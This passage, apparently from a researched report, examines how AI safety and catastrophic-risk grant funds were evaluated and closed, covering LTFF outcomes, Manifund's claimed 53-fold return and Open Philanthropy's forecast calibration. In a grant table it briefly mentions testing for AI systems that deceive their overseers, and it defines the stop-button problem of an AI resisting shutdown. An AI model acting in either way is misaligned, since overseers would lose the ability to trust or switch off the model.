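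Other files were less thorough. Longview's staff didn't have to make forecasts, and they checked any they made only when renewing a grant. In at least one case they had barely discussed how large the grant should be. Longview also had no common measure of how much good a grant did and no fixed threshold for funding. It ranked its options informally and funded those at the top. When Townsend raised this, Longview persuaded him that, with so few grants, its staff could make better use of their time finding and assessing projects than maintaining a threshold. That may be right for choosing among a handful of options, but the lack of a threshold makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the grants are getting better or worse from year to year.

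Townsend also criticised his own organisation, Giving What We Can, for leaving the case against a grant out of its public reports, even though Longview's internal documents almost always discussed it.

Donors who wanted to support research also needed to check what the fund paid for. Longview Philanthropy lists new grants for 2024 totalling about $1.29 million. Six European civil society organisations received $733,000 of this for emergency support related to the EU's AI Act. The rest went to placing technical experts in government, advice on AI and biosecurity policy, talks between the United States and China, and work on deterrence. None of the grant descriptions mentions technical AI safety research.

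### The Long-Term Future Fund and the even split

The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, was much closer to the research. Like Longview and Giving What We Can, it belonged to Effective Ventures. In 2019 and 2020 it held three grant rounds a year, each with roughly 50 applications and about $450,000 in grants, according to a former manager's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Over its lifetime, its grants averaged about $43,000. A few weeks of a specialist's time would cost a noticeable part of a grant that size, so its managers couldn't investigate most applications in depth.

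Giving What We Can concluded in 2023 that the fund attracted high-quality applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them. The fund could also use a lot more money, which made further donations more likely to be cost-effective. But the fund was slow to answer applicants, and its managers needed to keep more and better records of their reasoning. Giving What We Can attributed these problems mainly to a large rise in applications, which the managers had struggled to keep up with.

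Townsend compared the two funds on several points:

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recipients | individuals and small or new projects | larger organisations |
| Share of grants related to AI | higher | lower |
| Time spent on each grant | less | more |
| Defined threshold for funding | yes | no |
| What would happen without the fund | projects more likely to go unfunded | other funders more likely to pay |
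| Public explanations | less information, but more even-handed | more information, but little about downsides |
| Room to improve its process | more | less |

He could not tell from this where a donor's next dollar would do more good. He preferred Longview's process but didn't think this meant its grants were more cost-effective. Giving What We Can therefore recommended both funds and planned to split the Risks and Resilience Fund's budget evenly between them until its next evaluation. It chose an even split because it found no justifiable difference between the funds, so the split is not evidence that they were equally good.

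### What "no clearly better alternative" means

Giving What We Can recommended both funds partly because it knew of no clearly better way to reduce catastrophic risks. This is a sensible test for donors who have already decided to give in this area, since they have to pick the best available option even if every option is uncertain. But Giving What We Can had evaluated only two funds in the area and couldn't say which was better, so neither could fail by comparison with the other. It hadn't yet examined Founders Pledge's fund for catastrophic risks. Two of the three outsiders whom Townsend thanks for comments on his draft worked at Founders Pledge, so they were reviewing the evaluation of a rival.

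Whether Giving What We Can recommends a fund can depend heavily on the alternatives. In the same round, it did not recommend Movement Grants, a programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators, because it thought EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund was slightly better. It said it might have recommended Movement Grants if the other fund hadn't existed. A year later, Giving What We Can (2024) found that Movement Grants had improved substantially, and recommended it. If there had been a slightly better fund for catastrophic risks in 2023, one or both of the recommended funds might have been left off the list, even with the same grants and managers.

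The standard also doesn't require a fund to show that its past grants worked. When Giving What We Can evaluated GiveWell, it could check how good GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations were. The field of catastrophic risks has few such calculations to check. In *Review of past grants*, a discussion of a $100,000 grant for a video game, one participant told anyone who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour to stick to global health and not give to the LTFF.

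Giving What We Can acknowledges that the quality of its recommendations varies with the quality of charity evaluation in each area. A donor who sees these funds recommended alongside GiveWell's could easily miss that. Townsend says that he and his colleague had some direct experience of grantmaking on catastrophic risks but no deep expertise across the field, and that they should have consulted experts earlier. He adds that even experts often disagree about whether a particular grant does good or harm.

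The evaluations are still useful to donors who worry that a fund might be careless. The evaluators read private documents, found that Longview's staff usually considered objections, and published several criticisms of both funds. But the evaluations are much less help to donors who want to know whether the grants made anyone safer, since the one forecast check Townsend describes was of a grant that neither fund made.

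### Both funds close before a second evaluation

Giving What We Can (2025) listed re-evaluating both funds among its next priorities. In its 2025 round, it had covered only two evaluators in global health and wellbeing, GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, and spent about 20 researcher-days on each, twice its 2023 average. Neither re-evaluation had appeared by the time both funds announced in 2026 that they were closing, so donors had relied on the same verdicts for almost three years.

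During that time the Long-Term Future Fund published less about its reasons. Its last narrative report on individual grants appears to cover decisions up to March 2024. Besides the entries in its public database, it published fictionalised applications to show donors what it would do with more money. For example, *The grant decision boundary* includes a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research among projects that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. These examples help donors judge what extra donations would fund, and few funders publish anything like them, but nobody can look up a fictionalised project to see how it turned out. A second evaluation could have checked whether the managers' private records had improved since 2023.

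In August 2026, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Speaking for himself, he said that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do, such as Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons, and that other funders now made many of the grants that few had offered in 2017. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge they need to spot good ideas that others overlook.

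His last reason was legal and reputational risk. Many of the grants that most excited him went to individuals, companies or projects close to policy advocacy, and they took up a disproportionate amount of time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Over time he began to limit which grants he would consider, to suit the centre. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for the centre but not one he wanted to make. None of his reasons was that the fund's grants had failed, but the last one matters to past donors because they couldn't have learned from a list of grants that such limits were affecting the choices.

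EA Funds replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh didn't want to keep the old name because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can agrees that its 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to the new team. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* says Giving What We Can will evaluate the new fund once there is a record to review, most likely in early 2027.

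The new fund has full-time staff, which could fix the slow replies and thin records that Giving What We Can criticised. But the old fund deliberately relied on people who worked mainly in research, policy or running organisations, and the new one may lose some of their expertise. The new fund expects most grants to be below $150,000. It has promised quarterly reports that explain some of its choices, with the first due before the end of 2026. If it publishes them, donors will be able to follow its reasoning much sooner than they could through a formal evaluation.

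The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers planned to give roughly $0.9 million to the new fund and distribute the other $2.8 million to existing applicants and long-term projects, largely through Lightcone Commons. Because Habryka was also one of the old fund's managers, Lightcone waived its fees on this money. A commenter welcomed the waiver but saw a bigger conflict of interest in the choice of recipients, many of whom will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. Giving What We Can treats the money for the new fund as a positive signal, since the managers could have granted it themselves, but the signal is weak because EA Funds ran both funds and Parikh advises the new one.

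Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says that Longview closed this public fund because running one for several causes takes sustained attention and Longview is better suited to advising major donors. More than 2,000 people had contributed, and the fund had granted over $3.5 million in four years. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that this private fund distributed $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering donating more than $100,000. Smaller donors have therefore lost the Longview fund that published its grants, and Longview doesn't have to report to them on the larger one.

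Longview now refers its former donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which it says it hasn't evaluated in depth. That fund had itself been giving money to the Emerging Challenges Fund based on Giving What We Can's evaluation. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, donations received before October 2026 will still go to the final rounds of the two closing funds. Where later donations go will depend on new evaluations. The only one planned for 2026 in this area is of Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Giving What We Can says in *Risks and Resilience Fund* that it will probably hold some of the money until it finishes a wider set in early 2027. Until then, small donors who want a fund for AI safety will have to choose one that Giving What We Can hasn't checked.

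## What became of past grants?

The Long-Term Future Fund made 823 grants before it closed in 2026. The main published study of how a whole batch of them turned out, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, every recipient had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done something similar.

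He wanted most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time, so he searched Google and two forums for each recipient and contacted only a few recipients. He then sorted the grants into five classes.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
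| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Sempere found very little about another six, so the true share could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded. Measured by money, the range is 41% to 76%, which is wider because those six grants averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the other 17. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because he saw a conflict of interest. If those are also treated as unknown, the share of all 28 grants that did at least as well as expected is between 39% and 79%.

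The low end is probably too low. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

He reports "a 30 to 40% success rate" but doesn't explain the figure. His table gives a rate of 26% if only grants that beat expectations count as successes, and 48% if grants that met expectations also count.

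"Expected" is a loose standard. When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere said he had checked whether each grant achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasoning, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He hadn't seen the applications, and some of the published reasons give an evaluator little to test. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions* (2019) explains that the fund supported Ought, a nonprofit that tries out alignment ideas in real applications, partly to make it less dependent on the two sources that supplied almost all its money. The grant began to serve that purpose as soon as Ought received it.

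Sempere wrote a verdict on each recipient but published only two, as examples. He thought public criticism could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and that some of his verdicts might be wrong. He shared the full set with some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful.

One grant gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Before the grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund paid him $39,000 in each of those years, it spent about 8 cents a view (Sempere gives 7). Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund can't take credit for all of those views, but Sempere thought even 30 cents would be cheap. He classed the grant as more successful than expected, but said its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or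 some wider change, which he couldn't measure. A participant in a later forum discussion knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos, but nobody seems to have counted them.

The other example was a $50,000 grant for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept the centre running until 2020. After that it covered its own costs and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere, who is not Russian and found the centre hard to assess, relied on this account and judged the grant to have been as successful as expected.

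Both examples come from the favourable classes, so outsiders can't check how he decided that a grant had failed. Neither grant paid for research. The fund had a broad remit in those years, and the table combines research with community projects, videos and conferences, so it doesn't give a success rate for AI safety research.

Sempere wrote that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the rest. Gooen, who read the private version, agreed and said that few of the results had surprised him. Most individual researchers did visibly well. Those who didn't seemed to Sempere to have vaguer plans, but he warned that he might be calling the plans vague because the research had failed.

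### Why the success rate says little

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the table. Sempere found the result disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter thought the result was too good and that the fund should have taken more risk. Another pointed out that six grants had beaten expectations, six had fallen short and five had met them, which suggested that the managers had judged the grants' chances about right.

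The table isn't enough to settle this because it doesn't record how much good any grant did. Suppose one fund makes ten grants, and nine succeed and do one unit of good each. A second fund also makes ten grants, and its only success does 50 units of good. The first fund's success rate is 90% and the second's is 10%, but the second has done more than five times as much good, which is the kind of result that funders who practise hits-based giving aim for.

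A commenter noted that Sempere's results would look the same if a single grant, even one that fell short of expectations, had produced 99% of the impact. Sempere agreed that the lack of any measure of total value was one of the study's weakest parts. Another reader wanted a separate class for extraordinary successes and suggested that Roam, a note-taking program the fund had supported, might belong in it.

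Even with such a class, 23 grants may be too few. If one grant in 50 is a great success, a sample of 23 has a 63% chance of containing none. But repeated failure isn't encouraging either. Sempere said that some successes at a research organisation like GovAI would raise his expectations of it, but that repeated failures wouldn't.

The fund could have learned something more useful by comparing grants according to how much its managers' scores for each application differed. One manager said he would like to look back at the grants with the largest differences. If those grants produced more of the big successes than the ones everybody mildly liked, the fund should have backed whatever a single manager was excited about. The same comparison would show whether SFF is right to let one enthusiastic recommender direct money.

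### The video game

In June 2024, a forum writer called Nicolae went through EA Funds' grants database looking for results. The resulting post, *Review of past grants*, singles out $100,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund approved in July 2022 for a small company called Lone Pine Games. The grant was to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game outside EA Funds' own site. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it.

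The manager who had led the assessment replied that the grant was bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. He also said that most early-stage ventures of this kind produce nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. Another manager believed the company had put in the hours it promised. The fund had not tied the money to milestones, and he was reluctant to demand it back for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand what good progress meant.

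Nicolae claimed to have found many other cases, some worse, but didn't list them. One manager asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. Without that list, the video game is one failure that a critic picked out of hundreds of grants, which is as weak as evidence about the average grant as a success picked by the funder.

Even if the game had been finished, people might still have disagreed about whether it had achieved anything. Two managers who had worked at the same fund disagreed about a popular free game, already out for years, in which an AI makes paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days and conveyed the main ideas well, but one manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The other, who had approved the $100,000, said he knew several people who had found ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed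 that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

### Why the fund didn't check more

The fund required recipients to submit progress reports, and its managers looked closely at past work when a recipient applied for more money. They also informally reviewed grants that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly. In an earlier question-and-answer session, a manager explained that many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation of each one. He wanted to evaluate grants more systematically but expected to cover only a small percentage of them.

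By 2024 the fund had commissioned some evaluation work, but a manager said the results had disappointed them. He thought a better attempt should probably be a priority for the second half of that year. A colleague said public retrospectives would be among the first things he would do with more time.

The cost of evaluation is an obstacle but not a prohibitive one. A commenter proposed spending 2% of the money on an outside evaluator. For the fund's average grant of $43,000, that is $860, which might pay for a day or two of work. Pooled over three years at $1 million a year, it would be $60,000, which the commenter thought would pay a competent person to do a good review in four to six months. The reviewer could study a random sample in depth, which would avoid both Nicolae's problem and Sempere's. When Sempere's study came out, the head of EA Funds suggested another way to pay for reviews,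 in which he would give $2,000 for any evaluation that scored above a certain number of votes on the forum, whatever it concluded. This would protect critics, but it would also reward evaluations for appealing to forum readers.

Sempere's 23 grants make up about 3% of the fund's lifetime grants and 2% of its money.

### The largest funders and public programmes

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of its past AI grants, though its staff may have checked some of their forecasts privately. In public, it mostly reports selected achievements. For instance, it repeats a claim by the training programme MATS that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This figure measures an outcome, but it is the programme's own count. MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and some people that strong would have found such jobs without it.

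Other funders have grants old enough to study properly. The Future of Life Institute funded AI safety research in 2015, so an evaluator could now trace who stayed in the field and whether anyone built on the work. The programmes of the US National Science Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute are much more recent. For most of their awards, the most anyone could expect so far is a list of papers, which records only outputs. Auditors can check whether an agency followed its own rules and received the work it paid for, but they would have as much trouble as anyone else measuring a change in risk.

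### Regranting

Manifund has published more than most funders about how its early grants turned out. It got the idea of regranting from the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that gave outside experts their own grant budgets. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked there, suggested that Manifund do the same and introduced it to a donor.

In the process Manifund describes, a donor gives money to Manifund's charity and divides it among regrantors. Each regrantor picks projects, usually after talking to the people involved, and publishes a reason for each grant. Manifund's staff screen the grant, and the recipient should have the money in less than two weeks. Donors can raise a regrantor's budget if they like the results.

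Manifund argues that a part-time regrantor's first $100,000 of grants will often be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because many people know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. This is plausible for the first few grants. It also means regrantors often fund people they know.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, an average of about $15,000 per grant. The page quotes regrantors' reasons for many of the larger grants. Neel Nanda, for example, gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and says he had asked it to apply. The page has no column for what happened after the grants were made.

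Manifund has looked back at results twice. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) reviewed three favourite grants and three that seemed less suitable. Richardson had recently joined Manifund and called the review "low-confidence, hot takes", but it is franker than most funders' accounts. One favourite paid Gavin Leech for a new edition of a survey of AI safety research. The new edition got about half as many votes as the previous one, and Leech never produced the planned version for policymakers because Open Philanthropy declined to pay for it. Richardson thought the results were a bit worse than hoped but would still have made the grant. Nanda, who had helped pay for the survey, was less sure.

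The three weaker choices were all grants of $100,000 or more to organisations that already had other funders. In one case, Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson expected the project to do well but said that anyone who trusted Hendrycks's organisation could donate to it directly. Hendrycks objected to the example, saying that the project was only weeks old and that his earlier grant for a benchmark was similar but had had more time to show results.

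That earlier grant is on Manifund's 2026 list of its best early grants, which appears in an appeal for donations. The table shows what Manifund reports about each grant.

| Recipient | Amount | What it produced | What others did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | a new line of interpretability research | Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to the group it joined |
| Robert Long | $7,200 | five weeks of research on AI consciousness | funders gave over $2 million to Eleos AI, which he founded |
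| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | open-source interpretability tools | Google DeepMind and Anthropic used Neuronpedia's tools |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | over 3,000 questions that test for hazardous knowledge | researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models adopted it as a standard test |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | $38,000 | reporting on Chinese AI, including early coverage of DeepSeek | new funders helped it grow to five full-time staff |
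| Apollo Research | $335,000 | tests for AI systems that deceive their overseers | OpenAI and Anthropic worked with it to test models before release |

The evidence in the last column varies in strength. It is a real outcome when AI companies use a tool or other researchers adopt a benchmark. For Timaeus and ChinaTalk, the column mostly shows support from other funders. Eleos also carried out welfare evaluations of an Anthropic model, which are better evidence of its work than the $2 million.

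Manifund picked the six cases afterwards, by asking an AI agent to rank all its past regrants and using the first five and the eighth. The six cost about $741,000, or 15% of the money that regrantors have given. The $2 million given since the spring of 2025 is too recent to judge. Of the roughly $3.1 million given before then, the six cases cover about a quarter. Manifund doesn't have to describe the other three quarters in an appeal for donations, but a donor can't estimate the programme's value without knowing how those grants turned out.

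### The 53-fold return

For Timaeus, Manifund went further and put a price on its early support. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the research group as a start-up and its donors as shareholders. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Three years later, it joined Resolution, which received $160 million. Looking at the founding team, Manifund thought roughly half of Resolution came from Timaeus, but it credited Timaeus with only 20% to be cautious:

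0.20 × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 = 53

$143,000 × 53 = $7.6 million

Regranting had cost $5.2 million in total, so Manifund concluded that this one grant more than paid for the whole programme. Comparing one success with the entire budget is right for hits-based giving, but the $7.6 million figure is a problem.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. The stake is worth about $19 million if Timaeus deserves half the credit and about $1.9 million if it deserves 5%. The grant pays for the programme only if that share is above roughly 14%. The calculation also uses the full $160 million, of which only $108 million is guaranteed. Using the guaranteed sum and a 20% share, the stake falls to just under $5.2 million, which roughly covers the budget instead of exceeding it by almost half.

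The comparison with a start-up also leaves out dilution. A company usually raises money by issuing new shares, so each round shrinks the earlier investors' stakes. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same portion of itself every year. If that portion was 20% and all the shares were new, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the first donors' stake to 51% of its original size (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and its value from $7.6 million to $3.9 million. There is no correct figure because no shares exist, but a real investor would expect this deduction.

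A bigger problem is that the measure counts money raised as success. Resolution will spend most of its grant on work that hasn't been done yet. The later funders also weren't judging independently of the first ones. Manifund says in its announcement of the 2025 programme that public comments by two regrantors likely helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Timaeus founder Jesse Hoogland also thinks the early support helped significantly in winning later grants. If so, part of the 53-fold return measures the first grant's influence on later funders, and that part would be just as high if the research had led nowhere.

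The first grant also didn't decide whether Timaeus would exist. SFF gave it $455,000 a few months later, and Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding regardless. The regrantors' money let Timaeus start some months earlier and gave it some financial security. A donor who wants to know what a grant changed has to consider what other funders would have done, unlike an investor, who is entitled to a quarter of a company's value for owning a quarter of it even if somebody else would have bought the shares.

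Manifund still argues for tracking returns, because it would show which grantmakers have good judgment and let donors send more money to them. Investors in start-ups compete to find good projects early, and those who choose well end up with more money to invest. Among charities, each funder has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and a donor who spots a great project first gains little influence from it. Manifund also thinks timing matters more than most donors realise. In its view, the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than a similar donation today, so a fund shouldn't get much credit for backing MATS after everyone else had.

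This is a good reason to ask when a funder came in, which a list of grants without dates would not show. Later funding can also be useful as one sign among several, because the next funder has seen more of the work and is risking its own money. It becomes misleading when Manifund converts it into dollars and compares that figure with what donors paid.

The Timaeus grant funded a project meant to test whether developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing. The better evidence of its results is that, according to Richardson, the team and its collaborators have since published many papers and spoken at three leading AI companies, and their main idea seems to have held up. Richardson admits to having only a shallow understanding of the research. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor, understood it much better, but he had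 mentored Hoogland before funding him and now advises the group.

### Paying for results afterwards

The imaginary stake in Timaeus comes from an older idea that Manifund was set up to try, which is to pay charitable projects after they succeed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin had both proposed ways of doing this. In one version, a project issues impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for whatever it achieves.

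Suppose a founder raises $5,000 for a project by selling investors half the credit for it. A year later, a grantmaker decides that the results are worth $20,000 and buys all the credit for that amount. The investors and the founder each get $10,000. If the grantmaker instead decides that the project achieved nothing, the investors lose their $5,000. The final payment is a retroactive prize, so grantmakers pay only for results and investors take the risk of choosing badly. In theory, investors who are good at spotting good projects make money and go on to fund more.

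The best-documented trial took place in 2023. Manifold Markets and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, promised at least $20,000 in prizes for projects related to forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, investors funded 18 projects, and five judges assessed them about six months later. Some projects had collapsed and lost their investors all their money, while others were worth far more than investors had predicted. One of the organisers compared the totals in an analysis published with the results. Investors had put in about $26,000, and the judged impact was worth $21,000 to $31,000, so it is unclear whether they gained or lost as a group.

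In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, one judge writes that he thought investors, himself included, had picked the winners "not very" well. He also thought that Alexander had chosen better projects in an ordinary grant round, at least when comparing the typical recipient. But that round had offered much more money, which may have attracted more serious applicants or paid for more of their time. The trial therefore shows that the funding process works but gives no sign that it selects better projects than one careful person would.

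A second experiment did worse. Open Philanthropy had announced $225,000 in prizes for essays about AI, and Manifund offered to let entrants sell shares in their possible winnings. The experiment attracted only five essays, and Manifund later rated it 2 out of 10.

For a 2024 round, Manifund lined up larger buyers, including SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the following year's Astral Codex Ten grants. But by 2026 it had concluded that small trials were the wrong way to prove the idea. *What happened to impact markets*, its account of the effort, says the markets "didn't pan out" because few people have an investor's judgment and the arrangements took too much effort for small sums. Nobody signed up when Manifund's founder offered a session on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander.

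Manifund still considers such markets the best way known to coordinate large-scale giving. For now, it suggests that founders set up ordinary companies, which can sell real shares and collect prizes under existing law. It also plans demonstrations with pretend money, estimating the impact of past grants in public spreadsheets and comparing funds instead of individual charities.

A funder who pays for work after it is done still has to decide what the results were worth. The judges of the 2023 trial could see within six months whether people were using a new forecasting website. A buyer of credit for interpretability research would instead have to estimate how much that research had lowered the risk from AI. If the only available guide is how much other funders have given, the price will just reflect those funders' opinions.

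## How well can the results of grants be predicted?

Every grant depends on a prediction about how the project will turn out. If grantmakers write that prediction down as a probability with a deadline, someone can check it later, which is much cheaper than studying what the grant achieved. Open Philanthropy's staff recorded thousands of such predictions. More recently, a few groups have built AI tools to help donors judge proposals.

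A single result rarely proves a forecast wrong. A grantmaker who gives a project a 70% chance of success may have judged it correctly even if it fails, because three in ten such projects should fail. It takes many forecasts to see whether someone is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If half of all grantees meet their targets, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between applicants. The Brier score also takes into account how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here is an invented example with three forecasts:

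| Prediction | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grantee hires two researchers | 0.7 | yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| The project runs out of money | 0.2 | no | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| An AI company adopts the grantee's test | 0.9 | no | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.94, and dividing by the three forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.31. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who said 50% all three times would have done better, scoring 0.25, because the one confident mistake outweighed the two good forecasts.

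### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy's internal write-ups had an optional section for predictions, each with a probability, an event and a deadline. Open Philanthropy suggested that staff look through the write-up for expectations or worries they could turn into predictions. After the grant was approved, the predictions went into a database. The investigator usually marked them true or false while considering a renewal or, if there was no renewal, after the deadline.

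Prieto (2022) analysed the results for Open Philanthropy in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, typically three to eight per write-up. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 of those as true or false. The table shows how often the 743 came true. Each range includes its upper limit, so a 50% forecast is in the 40–50% row.

| Forecast | Number of predictions | Share that came true |
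|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Staff were fairly well calibrated over most of the range. The clearest exception is the last row, where only five of eight near-certain predictions came true. The sample is small, but if each prediction had a 90% chance of coming true, three or more of the eight would fail only about 4% of the time. Prieto advises the typical forecaster at Open Philanthropy to be less bold about things that feel almost certain.

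The overall Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 that staff would have got by always saying 50%. The score has three parts. Miscalibration makes it worse. Resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, makes it better. The remaining part depends on how common the events are, and is about 0.25 here because roughly half of them happened. Prieto puts resolution at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves about 0.004 for miscalibration:

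0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score only to about 0.213. Open Philanthropy's staff knew how uncertain they were but had limited ability to tell which predictions would come true. A third of their forecasts were between 40% and 60%.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal guide to forecasting, thought people could probably become well calibrated through reflection and training. Better resolution takes research into each question, but staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure spending more time on forecasts would be worthwhile, given the staff's other work.

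Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, almost the same as Open Philanthropy's investigators. The community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, averaged 0.150 on yes-or-no questions. Both groups answered different questions from the investigators and could update their answers as news came in, while the investigators forecast only once. These comparisons therefore don't show that amateurs would judge grants equally well.

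About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and 13% covered four years or more. Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, but the investigators chose their own questions and may have avoided distant events that looked too hard to predict. Research results that take years may therefore not be as predictable as this suggests. Accuracy improves with a longer horizon on PredictionBook, a website where users also choose what to forecast, but it got worse in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions.

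The scoring has two weaknesses. The investigator who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they were in contact with the grantee. Some predictions also left a lot of room for judgement, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. An investigator could score such a prediction generously without meaning to.

The scored predictions are also an unrepresentative sample. Of the 1,345 that were ready to be scored, 487 had no score yet, often because the grant was still active and might be renewed. Staff had looked at another 115 without giving a verdict. Some of these were too vague or took too much effort to check, and others concerned grants that never happened. The published figures don't show whether including the missing predictions would improve or worsen the score.

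Prieto also doesn't give a separate score for AI, and the overall score covers subjects as different as vaccine trials and cage-free eggs. Prieto says that three quarters of the funder's focus areas had Brier scores below 0.25, but doesn't say which areas did worse. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving's website still presented Prieto's analysis with the data from March 2022. The funder's AI programme has grown many times over since then, so the old score is weak evidence of how well its current staff predict.

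### Why a correct prediction may say nothing about impact

Many of the predictions were about outputs, or steps before them. One was a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts within three months and several senior staff within nine. Another was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain. Funders have good reason to check these things, since a group that can't hire probably can't do the work. But a correct prediction about hiring doesn't show that the grant reduced risk. A safety laboratory could hire two excellent researchers who then spend three years on a method that doesn't work.

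Predictions about renewal are even less direct evidence of impact. One example is a prediction that there was an 80% chance Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Such a prediction comes true if the funder still likes the grantee, whether or not that opinion is correct, so a funder could predict its own opinions perfectly and still be wrong about every project.

These forecasts also cover only what will happen if the grant is made, not what would happen without it. If a laboratory has an 80% chance of hiring two people with the grant and a 75% chance without it, the grant adds very little, but the database would record only the 80%. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might never know whether its grant caused a success, but he thought that checking predictions would hold staff accountable when they had no clear information about impact.

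Accuracy scores have another drawback for hits-based giving, because they barely penalize mistakes about long shots. Suppose many grants each have a 10% chance of a huge success, and a grantmaker estimates 5% for each. The grantmaker undervalues every grant by half, but their expected Brier score is only 0.0025 (the square of 0.05) worse than if they had correctly said 10%. Estimating 55% for a 50% chance worsens the expected score by the same amount but overstates the grant's expected value by only a tenth.

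Open Philanthropy's staff gave 44 events a chance of 10% or less, averaging 6%, and five of them (11%) happened. The difference could easily be luck, and some of the events may have been outcomes staff feared rather than successes they hoped for. A funder that relies on rare successes would learn more from a larger set of low-probability forecasts than from its average score across all grants.

### Manival, an AI grant reviewer

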